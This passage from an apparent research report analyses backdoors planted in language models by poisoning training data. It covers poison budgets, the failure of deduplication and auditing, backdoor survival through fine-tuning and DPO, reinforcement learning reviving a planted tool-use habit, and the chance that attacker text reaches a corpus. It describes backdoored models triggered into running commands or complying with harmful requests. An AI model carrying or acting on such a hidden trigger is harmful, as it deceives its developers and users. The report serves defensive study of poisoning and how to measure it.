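| Memorization | Protect slowly | Protect prompts that resemble them | Helps less, because success on new prompts depends on varied documents | Can work, since each document has its own effect |
| Shortcut feature | Protect little | Protect strongly | Removes copies that would otherwise count almost in full | Can fail, since the pattern lies across documents |
| Spare capacity | Protect once the model is crowded | Protect little in large models | Leaves more varied text, which may crowd the model sooner | Depends on how the model stores the backdoor |
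| Low interference | Protect only if they contain or resemble the trigger | Cancel about one poisoned document each | Can remove useful clean examples | Misses how rare the phrase is elsewhere |

Heavy training on more text defends against poisoning only under some explanations, so a developer who relies on it is assuming that the capacity or memorization explanation is correct. Under the shortcut and low-interference explanations, ordinary text would protect against triggers that are common phrases, but not against nonsense phrases, because they hardly occur in ordinary text.

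Deduplication cannot stop 250 poisoned documents that are all different. In tests by Graf and colleagues, a document-level deduplication filter did not change how much of the inserted text survived. Deduplication could even help the attack if the trigger is a common phrase whose clean uses are mostly in repeated page footers, because it would remove many of those clean uses.

Auditing documents one by one would also produce too many false positives. In a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, a classifier that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would flag about 2 million of them, and a reviewer would have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among them. If the network learns a shortcut, a better audit would search the whole corpus for rare phrases consistently followed by an unusual change in the text. This search would rely on the same consistency that makes the trigger easy to learn.

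### From a planted association to harm

A harmful behaviour may need more poison than a harmless switch to German, and it is also harder to measure. Souly and colleagues chose the German switch partly because a freshly pretrained model will continue harmful text anyway, so a backdoor that suppresses refusals becomes visible only after safety training.

The command backdoor in the agent study shows how large the gap can be. In a single run with the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter model of Hu and colleagues produced the command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4 percent of prompts, far below any rate that would count as N50.

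Harm also requires that the trigger appears in the deployed model's input and that nothing blocks the resulting action. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may run and checking commands before they run. These measures work whatever the trigger is. A risk estimate therefore has to multiply the chance of a working backdoor by the chance that the trigger appears and the chance that the action isn't blocked. N50 helps estimate only the first of these.

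### Survival through post-training

In an early experiment, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours at a poison rate of 0.1 percent. Three measurably survived fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The fourth, compliance with harmful requests, mostly disappeared.

Also in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in a Claude model by fine-tuning. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and models with hidden reasoning. Fine-tuning on good behaviour was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

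Souly and colleagues then simulated safety training on their own German backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions. But these examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does might not have examples that target it so directly.

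In the agent study, clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the any-of-32 success rate was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. For the rare trigger, the corresponding rates were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used preference data from the same public collection as Hu and colleagues. Its backdoor, planted by fine-tuning, made models comply with harmful requests, and clean DPO deactivated it in all three model sizes tested. The preference data concerned harmful requests, so it was directly relevant to that backdoor but had little to do with unwanted computer commands. Post-training may remove mainly what it contradicts, as the low-interference explanation would predict. The comparison is only suggestive,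 because the two studies also planted their backdoors at different stages.

The effect of model size is also unclear. Survival rose with size in the agent study, but in the company-preference experiment, fine-tuning left about 40 percent of the planted effect in the 65-million-parameter model and less than 15 percent in the two largest. Graf and colleagues scaled the data with model size, whereas Hu and colleagues kept it fixed. Only Hu and colleagues used a trigger. Running both behaviours through one pipeline would show which of these differences matters.

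### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning samples a model's responses and makes the ones that score well more likely. Lai and colleagues showed in November 2026 that this can revive a backdoor that fine-tuning left almost dormant. They planted a habit of consulting an outside source, which they had set up to give correct answers. Consulting it raised the model's scores, so ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data strengthened the habit.

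In the conditional version, the rate of the behaviour on new prompts with the trigger rose from about 1 to 30 percent in Qwen3-8B and from near zero to about 73 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the trigger, it stayed at zero in Qwen3-8B and around 7 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5.

An unconditional version shows how little warning a developer might get. In Qwen3-8B, the behaviour did not appear in the first 144 training steps but was nearly universal on training prompts by step 300. Those first 144 steps include about 9,200 responses at the batch settings Lai and colleagues list, so a test of several thousand prompts before reinforcement learning could easily have found nothing.

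The effect has limits. When Lai and colleagues ran the same 600 steps on a model with a lower rate of poisoned fine-tuning data, the behaviour did not grow. They also expect the training not to amplify behaviours unrelated to the reward, and to suppress behaviours that lower it. A switch to German would normally be unrelated to the reward or lower it. The attack also requires access twice, once to the earlier training data and again through an outside service that stays reachable during the developer's training run.

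For a behaviour that earns reward, N50 is the wrong threshold, because reinforcement learning may be able to strengthen the behaviour from a success rate far below 50 percent. On a log-logistic curve with a steepness of 4 and a ceiling near 100 percent, a success rate of 0.1 percent requires only 18 percent of N50, or 45 documents if N50 is 250. Developers should therefore test models for backdoors before and after reinforcement learning, and monitor their tool use during it.

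### Harmless markers in runs that laboratories already train

Laboratories train many small models before a large one. The K2-Horizon team, for example, used small runs to set its learning rates and choose its mix of data. A laboratory could fit the budget curve as part of its normal work by adding markers to such runs, each pairing a random nonsense phrase with a harmless behaviour such as switching to German.

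The eight poison counts proposed earlier for an expected N50 of 100 add up to 1,148 documents, or about 1.9 million tokens, which is 0.01 percent of the data in a 20-billion-token run. Like the grid, the experiment would need an unmarked run and a few runs with only one marker as controls. The laboratory should keep the phrases private, leave them out of any model it releases, and delete the marked models afterwards.

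The laboratory should then measure each marker again after mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The German switch would not detect the kind of amplification that Lai and colleagues found, so one marker should be a harmless answer style that scores slightly higher under the laboratory's own test reward. The useful results to publish are *a* and *c* with their uncertainty, the range of tokens per parameter, and the share of each marker's effect that remains after each stage.

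Outside researchers could do part of this with *K2-Horizon*, whose developers released 380 checkpoints along with the pretraining data and code. They could continue training from early and late checkpoints with marker documents mixed into the clean text, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia. The 7B model was trained on about 2,400 tokens per parameter, compared with 43 for the last Pythia checkpoint. The dense 32B model and a 36B mixture-of-experts model were trained on the same data, so comparing them would also test whether the mixture-of-experts architecture changes the budget.

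Publishing an exponent could help attackers plan. Anthropic argues that openness about poisoning favours defenders on balance, because attackers have to commit to their text before defenders inspect the data and the model. Publishing an exponent without phrases or documents would also give attackers little practical help.

### Whether access matters more than the exponent

One could object that the exponent matters little, since getting text into the training set is the hard part. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page is included could simply make the page longer.

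Graf and colleagues estimated access by simulating comments on ordinary web pages. About 3.4 percent of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13 percent chance that text aimed at a random page reaches the training set. Advertisements had essentially no chance, because their text does not appear in the pages that crawlers save. Differences in access can be far larger than the fourfold difference between *b* = 0 and *b* = 0.3.

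Filtering has a similar advantage. Even an imperfect filter increases the number of poisoned documents an attacker must plant, although Hu and colleagues argue that a small budget forces filters to be nearly perfect. A filter that catches 90 percent of poisoned documents multiplies the number required by ten, as much as *b* = 0.5 would over a hundredfold increase in data.

The exponent still matters when access is limited, because the two multiply. At an inclusion chance of 0.13 percent, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempted pages, and getting 25,000 in would take about 19 million. The access figure also comes from one open filtering pipeline and no live tests, and a better route would change it, while the exponent would apply to every route. The comments also averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them are probably a much weaker dose than 250 of the long documents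 in the pretraining series.

If *b* is 0.3 or less, a developer will gain more from tracking the sources of its text and filtering it than from training on more of it. If the grid shows the poison budget moving closer to the rate rule at high tokens per parameter, training on more clean text would become a real defence for small, heavily trained models, though perhaps not for the largest ones.
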